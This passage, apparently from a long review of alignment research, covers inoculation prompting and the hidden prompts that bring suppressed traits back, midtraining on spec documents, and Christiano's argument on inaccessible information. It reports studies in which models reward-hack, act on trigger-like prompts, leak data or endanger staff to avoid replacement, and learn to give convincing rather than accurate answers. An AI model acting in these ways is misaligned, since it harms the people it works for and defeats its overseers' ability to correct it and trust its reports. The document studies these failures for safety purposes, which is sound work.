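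Suppose playfulness is unwanted, k is 1, and the model scores 10 out of 100 for playfulness before training, while the training answers score 90. Ordinary training would raise the model's score to 90. If an instruction already raises it to 85, only 5 points are left to learn, so the model ends at 15. Now suppose empathy is wanted, and the model scores 40 before training, while the answers score 80. If asking for playful replies also raises empathy to 70, training adds only 10 points, and empathy ends at 50 instead of 80.

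Wichers and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained GPT-4.1 mini. Inoculating against brevity kept almost all of the wanted playfulness. Inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic. Across 32 measurements, k was consistently close to 1. The formula lets a trainer predict such losses with little effort, but it may not predict all of them. In Tan and colleagues' first experiment, asking for Spanish also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capital letters. They could not explain why, and it didn't happen in Qwen.

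### Prompts that bring the trait back

A more serious objection is that inoculation may hide a trait instead of preventing it. The rule "be malicious when told to be malicious" fits the inoculated data, but so does "be malicious whenever the prompt describes what kind of assistant you are". If every training prompt contains the same instruction, the data don't determine which words should trigger the malice.

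Dubiński and colleagues found that models learn triggers broader than the instruction itself. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The resulting models behaved well with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code.

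In another experiment, the training data mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions in a distinctive format, whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When a question used that format, models trained on these data gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when given the inoculating instruction. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led models to call themselves Hitler at substantial rates.

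The results varied with the random seed. Given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. The runs used the same data, so the data evidently did not determine which prompts would trigger the behaviour. When the inoculating instruction was instead to answer a personal question as a well-known twentieth-century person might, the behaviour returned only under prompts very similar to that instruction.

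*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that brought a trait back most strongly also produced internal states close to those the inoculating instruction produced. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. A developer who checks only for prompts that look similar to the instruction may therefore miss some triggers. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours.

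Hidden triggers can also arise without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with code making up 20 per cent of the data. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of general questions under ordinary conditions, but to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Even the control data set in which users asked for insecure code for legitimate purposes left a trigger in GPT-4.1. Models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question had a similar educational framing.

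The researchers still think such methods may be worth using, because they often remove the misbehaviour under ordinary prompts and reduce it under others. But developers could mistake a clean result on standard questions for proof that the trait has gone.

### Narrowing the trigger

One remedy is to include examples that distinguish the rules. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculating instruction only to training examples that show the unwanted trait. Clean examples get other prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and negations of the instruction. The model therefore sees similar wording paired with normal behaviour, which helps separate the possible rules just as a photograph of a husky on grass would separate the two husky rules. The paper presents this as a way to reduce the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait while preserving wanted ones, but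 it requires someone to sort the examples first.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds a new token to the model's vocabulary to mark an environment in which bad behaviour belongs, since an invented word might be less likely to match anything in a normal prompt. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. Prompts with cues such as "sandbox" or "simulation" still raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 21 per cent to between 38 and 51 per cent on familiar kinds of test. Negating the inoculating instruction or replacing the new token with English synonyms also often brought out the behaviour, though this varied greatly between seeds.

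Another remedy is to train the model on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, then fine-tuned it on those lies with the same instruction. They discarded every answer containing a word that begins with "a" so that the model would have something to learn. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to general questions when given a harmless variant of the instruction or the opposite instruction. When given the exact instruction, it gave misaligned answers about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent for a version trained on another model's lies.

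This agrees with the explaining-away account, because an instruction that has just produced an answer should explain it almost completely. In further tests with two other models, the trait returned more readily when the training answers had been less probable under the model before training. However, in a version of the trivia experiment with a longer instruction, training each model on its own answers greatly reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not help Qwen3-32B.

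### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, who used inoculation prompting in production training and reported 75 to 90 per cent less emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Riché and colleagues also warn that the instruction can lead the model to explore more of the unwanted strategies if it is present while the model tries out answers.

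Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and others proposed in October 2025, uses one prompt to generate answers and a different one to train on them. In the procedure Wichers and colleagues outline, the model answers an ordinary prompt, and the trainer then adds the inoculating instruction before updating the weights on that answer. The model is not asked to cheat while it generates answers, but the added request accounts for any cheating during training. According to Tan and colleagues, Azarbal's group found that this can reduce specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of its task but not its purpose. The drawback is that the training answers no longer come from the prompt that accompanies them.

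### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

An instruction can account for a trait only if it makes the model show that trait. This rules out traits the model refuses to show, as when a safety-trained model is asked to write hate speech, and abilities the model lacks. Riché and colleagues therefore replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They first train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on data that contain both wanted and unwanted traits. Afterwards they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

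In one test, the training answers were in French, but a cipher had shifted every letter. The model couldn't write in this cipher on request, so instructing it to use the cipher didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With a cipher adapter attached during training, the model learned to write in French without reliably acquiring the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model where an instruction had failed to.

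Riché and colleagues looked for accidental triggers in three experiments, using prompts that negated the inoculating instruction, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Inoculation prompting left triggers of all these kinds, but they found none with the basic adapter. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no triggers beyond those already in the original model, though they call this result weak evidence. The adapter may avoid creating triggers because it is removed before people use the model, so no prompt can reactivate it.

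Across nine experiments, however, the basic adapter retained less of the wanted trait than an instruction did. Two variants that let the model adjust the adapter's strength retained more, but they suppressed the unwanted trait less and brought back some of the triggers. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of any overall advantage is uncertain.

Controls with other adapters gave results similar to controls with other instructions. An adapter with random weights did nothing useful. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait somewhat, but much less than the right adapter did, and it also reduced the wanted trait. So part of the effect may come from the model linking whatever it learns to the presence of any adapter.

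### Removing a concept during training

In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and others proposed in 2025, a person reads descriptions of features inside the model and marks those that should play no part in the task. During training, the method projects the marked features out of the model's internal representations, just as a background direction can be projected out of a picture's representation, so the model has to reduce its error by other means. This applies a human prior directly, since the person rules out a hypothesis before the model can learn it. The method requires neither an instruction nor examples of the unwanted trait.

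In Riché and colleagues' comparison, concept ablation did worse on average than the adapters, inoculation prompting and preventative steering, which pushes a model's internal activity towards the unwanted trait during training. Concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting on traits that a prompt could not bring out. These results come from one group's implementation and varied greatly between experiments.

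The person's choice of features matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) also blocks selected internal features during fine-tuning, in a model that makes predictions from clinical text. Blocking features related to artefacts in the records improved the predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

### Knowing what to name

All these methods require someone to recognise the unwanted trait before training. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation of inoculation prompting, and it also applies to adapters, for which the trainer must supply a set of examples instead of a sentence. The trait may not be obvious from the training data. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, the model became misaligned on other subjects. The "malicious,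 evil" instruction reduced this misalignment too, but few people would have thought of malice from reading the training data.

An instruction sometimes works even if it describes the training data only in general terms. Tan and colleagues built a data set in which insecure code appeared only when a secret string was in the prompt. An instruction saying that the assistant was malicious when the prompt contained "an unusual token" prevented most of the resulting misalignment, although it did not give the string or say which examples contained it. An instruction that mentioned malice but no trigger was much less effective. The trainer therefore still had to suspect a hidden trigger, even without specifying its details.

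Adding an unnecessary instruction seems to do little harm. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated data that did not contain the unwanted trait, they found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions in general. A trainer could therefore inoculate against several suspected traits as a precaution. However, when the data did contain the trait, inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

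## Explanatory documents read before ambiguous examples

A trainer can explain behaviour that the model should keep, as well as using inoculation prompting to explain away behaviour that it shouldn't. Suppose every fine-tuning example shows an assistant preferring cheap cheese. If the model has already learned from other texts that this assistant likes cheap cheese because it values things everyone can afford, the examples might teach the model to favour affordable things in general.

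*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training stage based on this idea. A model spec is a developer's document stating how its model should behave and why. Developers usually teach a spec by fine-tuning on conversations in which the model follows it. Li and colleagues suspect that these conversations do not fully specify the principles behind them, so a model can copy the behaviour and still act badly in an unfamiliar situation.

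### How the documents enter training

The method has four steps:

1. The developer writes a spec that gives reasons for the intended behaviour.
2. A language model turns the spec into a large, varied set of documents that discuss it, such as memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies.
3. The model trains on these documents as ordinary text, as it did in pretraining.
4. The model then fine-tunes on conversations that show the intended behaviour.

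In Bayesian terms, the documents should change the odds between two possible values, and examples that fit both values equally well then leave those odds unchanged.

### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

Li and colleagues tested this with conversations in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, from liking American things, or just from a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two Llama 3.1-8B base models, each on the documents for one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

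Each model generalised to the value in its own documents. The affordability model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Control models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese data, showed the values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese data.

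According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value. Documents in which the two merely appeared together were not enough.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and got weaker results. They wanted to know whether the documents change what a model learns from the examples, or simply push it towards the value directly. Their test uses four versions of each model:

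score = T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is how often a model shows the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives pro-American answers 40 per cent of the time with neither kind of training, 40 per cent after the examples only, 60 per cent after the documents only and 75 per cent after both. The score is 75 − 40 − 60 + 40, or 15 points. The score would be zero if the combined effect of the documents and examples equalled the sum of their separate effects. The table gives the real scores in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

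| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.3) | 16.0 (11.0 to 21.0) |
| Gemma | 11.5 (6.9 to 16.2) | 4.3 (0.4 to 8.1) |
| OLMo | −0.8 (−5.6 to 3.9) | 9.2 (4.9 to 13.6) |
| Qwen | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.8) | 2.0 (−2.9 to 6.9) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 19.9 (13.9 to 26.0) | 1.0 (−3.2 to 5.2) |
| Granite | 8.4 (3.9 to 12.9) | 6.2 (1.9 to 10.6) |

Seven of the twelve intervals lie entirely above zero, one only just, and the other five include zero. The model with the largest effect for affordability showed none for pro-American values, and Llama showed the reverse. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo, the American documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese examples than with them. OLMo still has a positive score because the cheese examples reduced pro-American views even more in the version without documents.

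Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, and they trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues used four random seeds.

The score also depends on the scale. Suppose the odds of a pro-American answer start at 1 to 100, and the documents and the examples each multiply them by ten, whether or not the other is present. The rate of pro-American answers is then about 1 per cent with neither, 9 per cent with either alone and 50 per cent with both. This gives a score of 33 points, even though neither kind of training changed the other's effect on the odds. Conversely, a model that already gives nearly every answer the documents favour has little room for a positive score.

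### Agents that learn they may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent harms people or its employer to protect itself or its goals. In these tests, the model handles a company's email and reads that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

The researchers wrote a spec about such motives. It explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges with a user, so the models were new to long tasks with tools.

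The comparison method is based on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model on answers together with written reasoning about the spec. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, with Baines and colleagues' measurements of the same released models in brackets.

| Model | Before spec training, % | Fine-tuning with written reasoning, % | Documents, then the same fine-tuning, % |
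|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 (67) | 48 (48) | 5 (3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 (51) | 14 (14) | 7 (11) |

The large gain on Qwen2.5 holds up well. On Qwen3, the documents' advantage over fine-tuning alone was 7 points in the original measurements and about 3 in the new ones. The documents helped even when the fine-tuning answers contained no written reasoning. On both models, using the documents and fine-tuning on answers without reasoning beat fine-tuning on answers with reasoning but no documents. This could help developers who check a model's reasoning for bad intentions and would rather not train the reasoning directly, since that might make it less informative.

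Li and colleagues tested whether more examples could replace the documents by varying the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens (words or parts of words). Adding the documents reduced misalignment at every size. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to match the result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many without written reasoning and 10 times as many with it.

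But with enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show whether the documents help. The researchers say the method might not add much to a developer's most intensive reasoning training. According to The Decoder, they also note that they studied only one form of misalignment and did not test the method against reinforcement learning.

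The spec also closely matched the test. The email task was new in form, but it was designed to provoke self-preservation, a motive the documents discussed. These results are therefore weaker evidence about dangers that a spec's writers have not anticipated.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

A developer writing a spec has to decide how much to explain. Clear rules are easy to check, but they may not cover a new situation. A model that has learned the reasons for the rules might work out what to do, though reasons can be too vague to constrain it.

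Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The Qwen models trained on equal amounts of data for each spec.

Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the bare rules. Giving reasons did more to prevent what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For instance, a model told to prevent irreversible actions might argue that the rule covers its own deletion.

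| Spec | Policy misuse in Qwen2.5, % | Policy misuse in Qwen3, % |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

Giving the reason for a rule may help here because it excludes some readings of the rule. "Avoid irreversible actions" could apply to deleting a model, but that reading is much less plausible when the text adds that the rule exists to keep people in control. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general advice to behave like an ethical human.

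### Google's attempt with Gemini

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted the method to a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a document listing positive traits and generated two kinds of data from it. The midtraining data described a world in which Gemini has these traits, using formats such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers. The fine-tuning data showed an assistant displaying the traits as it gave advice on difficult situations.

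The researchers measured the results with four safety tests unlike the training data:

- The model acts as a therapist while another model, playing a client with delusions, tries to get it to confirm them.
- The model works on a task where breaking a constraint would improve its performance.
- The model faces the threats and conflicts of the agentic misalignment tests.
- An auditing model spends five turns trying to make it violate one of its traits.

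Fine-tuning improved the results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining improved most of them and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. General capabilities stayed about the same.

Midtraining produced no positive results for many weeks before these, and it often badly damaged the model's abilities. The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model rather than one already trained to chat. Damage to a trained assistant can look like good behaviour, since a model that can no longer use its tools will not use them to do harm.

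The team tried to teach "appropriate agency" by fine-tuning a model on examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of an unclear question. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but if all the questions were unclear, "ask when the question is unclear" and "always ask" fit the examples equally well.

The team now uses a language model to search batches of examples for recurring patterns and count how common each one is. In one data set, many answers began by validating the user's feelings. Removing those examples reduced the share of the trained model's answers that began this way from 26 to 20 per cent, but didn't change how often the model confirmed delusions. A safety score therefore doesn't always reflect habits the model learned from its data.

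Documents can overrepresent a trait in the same way. If every document puts Gemini in a situation that calls for the trait, the model may learn to display it everywhere. The team's most effective document also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, but the team did not test the effect of that explanation separately.

### What changes in the model

At least three mechanisms could explain these effects. The documents might train the model directly on the target value, so that pro-American texts make it more pro-American and the cheese examples add little. They might teach it what people expect of it, which it may or may not act on. Or they might work as a prior, making one explanation of the later examples more plausible than another.

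If the documents train the value directly, they should have an effect without any examples. This explanation fits Baines and colleagues' Qwen model, whose preference for affordable things rose by a similar amount with or without the cheese conversations. It fits poorly with Llama's pro-American results and with the finding that documents worked only if they attributed the behaviour to the value.

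Baines and colleagues' main experiment separates the possibilities more clearly because it uses a fictional world about which the models have no existing biases. In this world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A clerk that follows a set of rules called the Charter chooses by factors such as a crew's skill and how many voyages it has already had that year, but never by price. A profit-maximising clerk picks the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents about one kind of clerk or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which both kinds would choose the same crew.

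The table shows how GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, answered when the approaches disagreed. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents | Before the examples: Charter / cheapest, % | After the examples: Charter / cheapest, % |
|---|---|---|
| About Charter-following clerks | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 |
| Unrelated | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 |
| About profit-maximising clerks | 19 / 30 | 5 / 92 |

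Before the examples, the model trained on Charter documents and the model trained on unrelated documents both chose the Charter's crew over the cheapest by a little more than two to one. After training on identical examples, the first model favoured the Charter's crew by about 13 to 1, while the second leaned towards the cheapest. Direct training on the value cannot easily explain this gap, because the two models hardly differed until they had learned from the examples. However, many of the answers from before the examples were unreadable, and each figure comes from a single training run.

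About half the documents worked through particular assignments, and some of the effect comes from these worked examples rather than from explanation. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the full set of documents raised the share of Charter choices from 22 to 65 per cent. Documents that described the practice without working through any cases raised it only to 37 per cent.

The documents also did little for rules that the examples left out. The Charter has seven clauses that can decide a choice, and the researchers fine-tuned some models on examples that clearly followed the Charter but depended on only five of those clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 53 per cent of the time with the documents and 19 per cent without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the language's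 rules made the models use the other rules less often than they had after reading the documents alone.

### Knowing the rules without following them

Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the intended traits when asked about good principles for an AI but did not reliably show them in conversation. This supports the view that documents can teach a model which traits people expect without changing its behavior.

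Baines and colleagues deliberately produced the same gap. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk violated the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The share of choices that followed the Charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. Yet a developer who only asked about the Charter could hardly have told this model from the one trained on purely ambiguous examples, because both knew its clauses equally well and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

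Among the prompts tried on Gemma 3 27B models trained on Charter documents, only one that set out the rules in full made a significant difference. Telling the models to act as an AI dispatcher, or naming the Charter and telling them to follow it, did not. These reminders should have helped if knowledge of what people expect were guiding the models' choices.

How a model uses the documents could also depend on when it trains on them. The models in the cheese experiment had not yet learned to act as assistants, but the Qwen models in the agentic tests had. A model that already has an identity might learn the documents as facts about what its developers want to see. A capable model could come to view them that way later if it recognised them as artificial. None of these experiments tests these possibilities directly.

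### When a few examples contradict the documents

The fall from 90 to 13 per cent is roughly what one would expect if the documents act as a prior. The other 98 per cent of the assignments fit both approaches, so only the 164 exceptions distinguish them, and all of these favour the cheapest crew. If each approach allows for one wrong label in a hundred, every exception multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 99, so four exceptions would be enough to overturn prior odds of a million to one against it.

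The effect was smaller in the other direction. After training on profit documents and then on examples of which 2 per cent favoured the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often, by 46 to 38 per cent. In most of the other models and at most document sizes, the documents made little or no difference once the examples included exceptions.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with a Bayesian account. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the answers in the fine-tuning examples for the agentic tests with ones that violated the spec. When they replaced 2 per cent, a Bayesian learner would have treated the exceptions as mistakes, because the other 98 per cent clearly supported the intended behaviour. But misalignment in Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 per cent. The documents still gave some protection, because misalignment reached 65 per cent without them. When a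 fifth of the answers violated the spec, misalignment was 67 per cent even with the documents, the same as before any spec training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting level only when 80 per cent of the answers violated the spec.

Li and colleagues reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5. Baines and colleagues point out that the curve started at about 50 per cent misalignment with no contrary examples, although the same paper elsewhere gives 5 per cent for that condition. Starting so high left less room for the contrary examples to increase misalignment noticeably.

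### What survives later training

A developer would normally train a model much further after the documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the advantage from documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in place of supervised examples. Without written reasoning, a model trained on Charter documents followed the Charter only 8 percentage points more often than the control. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter word for word before choosing the cheapest crew.

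OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a similar loss in a model comparable to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of fiction, news and other texts in which AIs behave well, and another on texts in which AIs behave badly. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. They mostly scored alike on more realistic conversations, and neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents on agentic tasks. The copy trained on texts about badly behaved AIs did better on one test of concern for human well-being.

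OpenAI used stories about AIs in general, without a spec or any examples for the documents to explain, so it tested documents alone, not Li and colleagues' full method. However, Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and others at Anthropic in which documents about a constitution improved behaviour on unfamiliar agentic tests, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues, who could test only published methods, expect the leading companies to have better ones.

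## Questions whose answers people cannot check

Baines and colleagues could measure how often a model followed the Charter because they had written its rules and knew which crew each rule required. Anyone who knows dogs can also check the label on a photograph of a husky. But people may also want to ask an advanced AI system questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether intruders have secretly taken over a computer or whether a plan will leave people better off in ten years. Nobody can then supply the example that would separate two hypotheses, or notice afterwards that the network learned the wrong one.

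Paul Christiano described this problem in two posts from 2020, *Inaccessible information* and *Better priors as a safety problem*. He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would supply it anyway. His example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what she says. To predict well, the model may have developed a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking. But nobody can check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?", and the training doesn't reward the model for describing that picture.

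### The argument and its weak points

Suppose developers now train the model to answer questions. Christiano's argument that it may learn the wrong rule has four premises:

1. Developers can reward only answers that they are able to judge.
2. The rules "answer accurately" and "answer whatever will look right to people" fit this training equally well.
3. The convincing rule may be simpler than the accurate rule.
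4. Networks tend to learn the simpler of two rules that fit equally well.

If all four hold, the network may learn the convincing rule and go on using it where people's judgement is wrong.

Developers can judge more answers than they could produce. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes notes that reinforcement learning only needs people to recognise a good answer, that AI assistance may help them recognise a good explanation, and that experiments can settle some open questions. But she doubts that these methods would cover everything a model might learn from unlabelled data.

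The claim that the two rules fit equally well assumes people never make mistakes in training. When they do, the convincing rule can fit better. Suppose people mark 1,000 answers and get 10 wrong in predictable ways. The accurate rule gives the correct marks a probability of 0.99 and the mistaken ones 0.01, while the convincing rule anticipates the mistakes and gives every mark 0.999. The convincing rule's log-likelihood is then about 55 nats higher, enough to overturn prior odds of 10²³ to 1. A weak model may understand people too poorly to predict what they will believe, so it would do better with the accurate rule. Christiano expects this protection to disappear by the time models are about as capable as people.

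He thinks the convincing rule may be simpler because it reuses what the model can already do. When asked whether Alice is happy, the model only has to predict which answer would sound most believable to the person asking, and it already predicts human behaviour. The accurate rule needs extra machinery to turn a representation of Alice's mind into words.

The main objection is that reporting the answer may be simpler for a model that already has it. To follow the convincing rule, the model has to work out what is true and then also what people will believe, so stopping after the first step could save computation. Christiano accepts that the convincing rule takes more computation, but replies that it may still have the shorter description, just as a program of a few lines can run for hours. Developers could try to make training favour rules that are quick to compute over rules that are short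 to state, but he doubts that they could do so without making the network worse at its other tasks.

Both rules use the same knowledge of the world, so the comparison depends on what each adds to it. Suppose, for illustration, that putting Alice's feelings into words took 2,000 bits and replacing the question took 500. The convincing rule would then be 1,500 bits shorter, however many examples the training included. Pretraining could reverse that order. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people describe how they feel, so connecting its representation of happiness with the word "happy" may take very few bits. The same text has also trained it extensively to predict what people find believable. The argument is probably weakest for everyday concepts that a model has learned together with their names, and strongest for knowledge that people have no words for.

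The evidence that networks prefer simple rules comes largely from small problems, such as Shah and colleagues' experiments with pictures of digits and vehicles. It does not show that the same preference decides between honest and strategic answers. According to *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, the unfavourable prior in a related argument about the goals of AI systems is more asserted than defended. The order of training might also matter, because a weak model that starts by answering straightforwardly might keep that habit through later training, though Christiano considers this too fragile to rely on. His argument describes a way training could fail but does not show how likely that failure is.

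### Learners hidden inside a prior

*Better priors as a safety problem* raises a more abstract concern about universal priors such as Solomonoff's. These priors give some weight to every computable pattern, and therefore to programs that are themselves learners with their own priors.

Christiano gives the example of an inefficient programming language in which a programmer must type every character ten times. A rule that should take 1,000 characters then takes 10,000. An interpreter for a better language would take 2,000 characters instead of the usual 200, but it could then read the rule in its ordinary 1,000 characters, for a total of 3,000. A search for short programs would therefore find the interpreter plus the rule before it found the rule written out directly.

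Christiano thinks an intelligent agent could play the same role as the interpreter. The agent could reason about which worlds are plausible, arrive at a much better prior than "any random program", and so predict the data more efficiently. It might want something other than good predictions, and predict well only while doing so helped it get what it wanted.

He says it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice, and his argument is clearest for Solomonoff's idealised learner, which nobody can build. Still, the problem explains why he wanted to replace the prior instead of working around it. If the outer system's prior is as good as any prior a learner inside it could find, the inner learner has no advantage.

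### Evidence on how honesty generalises

Some experiments suggest that honesty can carry over from one setting to another. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a model trained in disclosure also disclosed exploits that it learned later. Baines and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results, because their models' stated preference for rules over profit revealed little about whether the models followed the Charter.

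Researchers can measure honesty only on questions whose answers they know. A model that gave whatever answers people would find convincing would also pass any test whose answers it predicted people could check, so good results on such tests are limited evidence of honesty on questions that nobody can check.

Researchers can also look for a model's knowledge in its internal activity rather than its answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to the models' internal activity. The probes usually recovered a model's knowledge regardless of its answers, especially when they used the middle layers.

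This supports the objection that reporting an answer may be simple, since a very simple classifier could extract it. However, Mallen and colleagues created the errors themselves, so they knew the right answers. When people know the right answers, a probe that tracks the truth gives the same results as one that tracks human opinion. The experiment therefore could not show which a probe would follow on harder questions.

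### What the scheme demands of z

Imitative generalisation was meant to make the choice between the two rules harmless. If people could learn everything the network had learned from D, they could answer the difficult questions themselves. An answer that looked right to them would usually be accurate, and a network could safely imitate those people.

This requires z to contain nearly everything useful that a network could have learned. Barnes warns that if people lack some of the model's knowledge, the model may suggest plans that look good to them but have serious hidden downsides. But people must also be able to use and judge z.

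A few pages of text are easy to use and fairly easy to judge, but they hold too little information. Barnes doubts that language could efficiently convey all that a vision model knows. She thinks protein folding would be even harder, because people have no natural talent for it that a text could draw on. She compares the problem to a blind person labeling photographs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to calculate edges from individual pixel values before they could mention ears or tails. They would be extremely long, and the reader's knowledge of dogs would help little in judging whether the calculations were sensible.

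### A library that nobody reads in full

Christiano therefore considered making z an enormous library, with another network producing any part of it on request, such as the millionth word. He thought one continuous text would probably be unworkable and preferred a tree, in which each item refers to slightly simpler ones until the items are simple enough for a person to read directly. If every item had 1,000 words and referred to ten more, the tenth level alone would hold a trillion words, but a reader following one branch would read only 10,000.

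People would use amplification or debate to consult this library. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to copies of a model that has learned to imitate the person. A new model then learns to imitate the person working with this help, and the cycle repeats with harder questions. In debate, which Barnes discussed on AXRP, models argue over the answer to a question and a human judges who won. Here the debaters would argue about what to predict for an input x if everything in the library were true. They could quote the passages that supported their answers, so the judge would not need to read the rest.

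*Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a more familiar comparison, a person who is allowed to spend a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. They would answer much better than they could from memory, but they would still use their own judgement to decide what the articles implied.

For a single prediction, the person has to judge only a few passages at a time. The plan fails if a question cannot be split into parts that a person can judge, or if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw nobody can show briefly. Christiano also expected amplification and debate to miss some of what a network learns from raw data, which is partly why he proposed searching for z.

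### The probability of something too large to read

Identifying one dog might require only the pages about similar dogs, but the prior term in the objective is the probability that the entire library is true, so a single statement that is certainly false reduces that probability to zero. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and others in which a language network moved gradually from one sentence to another and produced "i can't do it" immediately followed by "i can do it". A library generated this way would contradict itself unless it attached a probability to each statement, which would make the library even harder to score.

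Irving wrote notes on this problem in January 2021, and Evan Hubinger published them in April 2022 as *Learning the smooth prior*, together with Rohin Shah's objections. The title refers to the chain of near-paraphrases that leads by small steps from huskies to tomatoes.

Shah suggested that a debate between two models could settle the library's probability. One model might assign it 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half if the first is true. Its opponent might assign it 10⁻²⁴, because it gives the second half 10⁻¹¹. They would keep halving the disputed part until they disagreed about a single sentence. For a library of a million sentences, this would take about 20 rounds.

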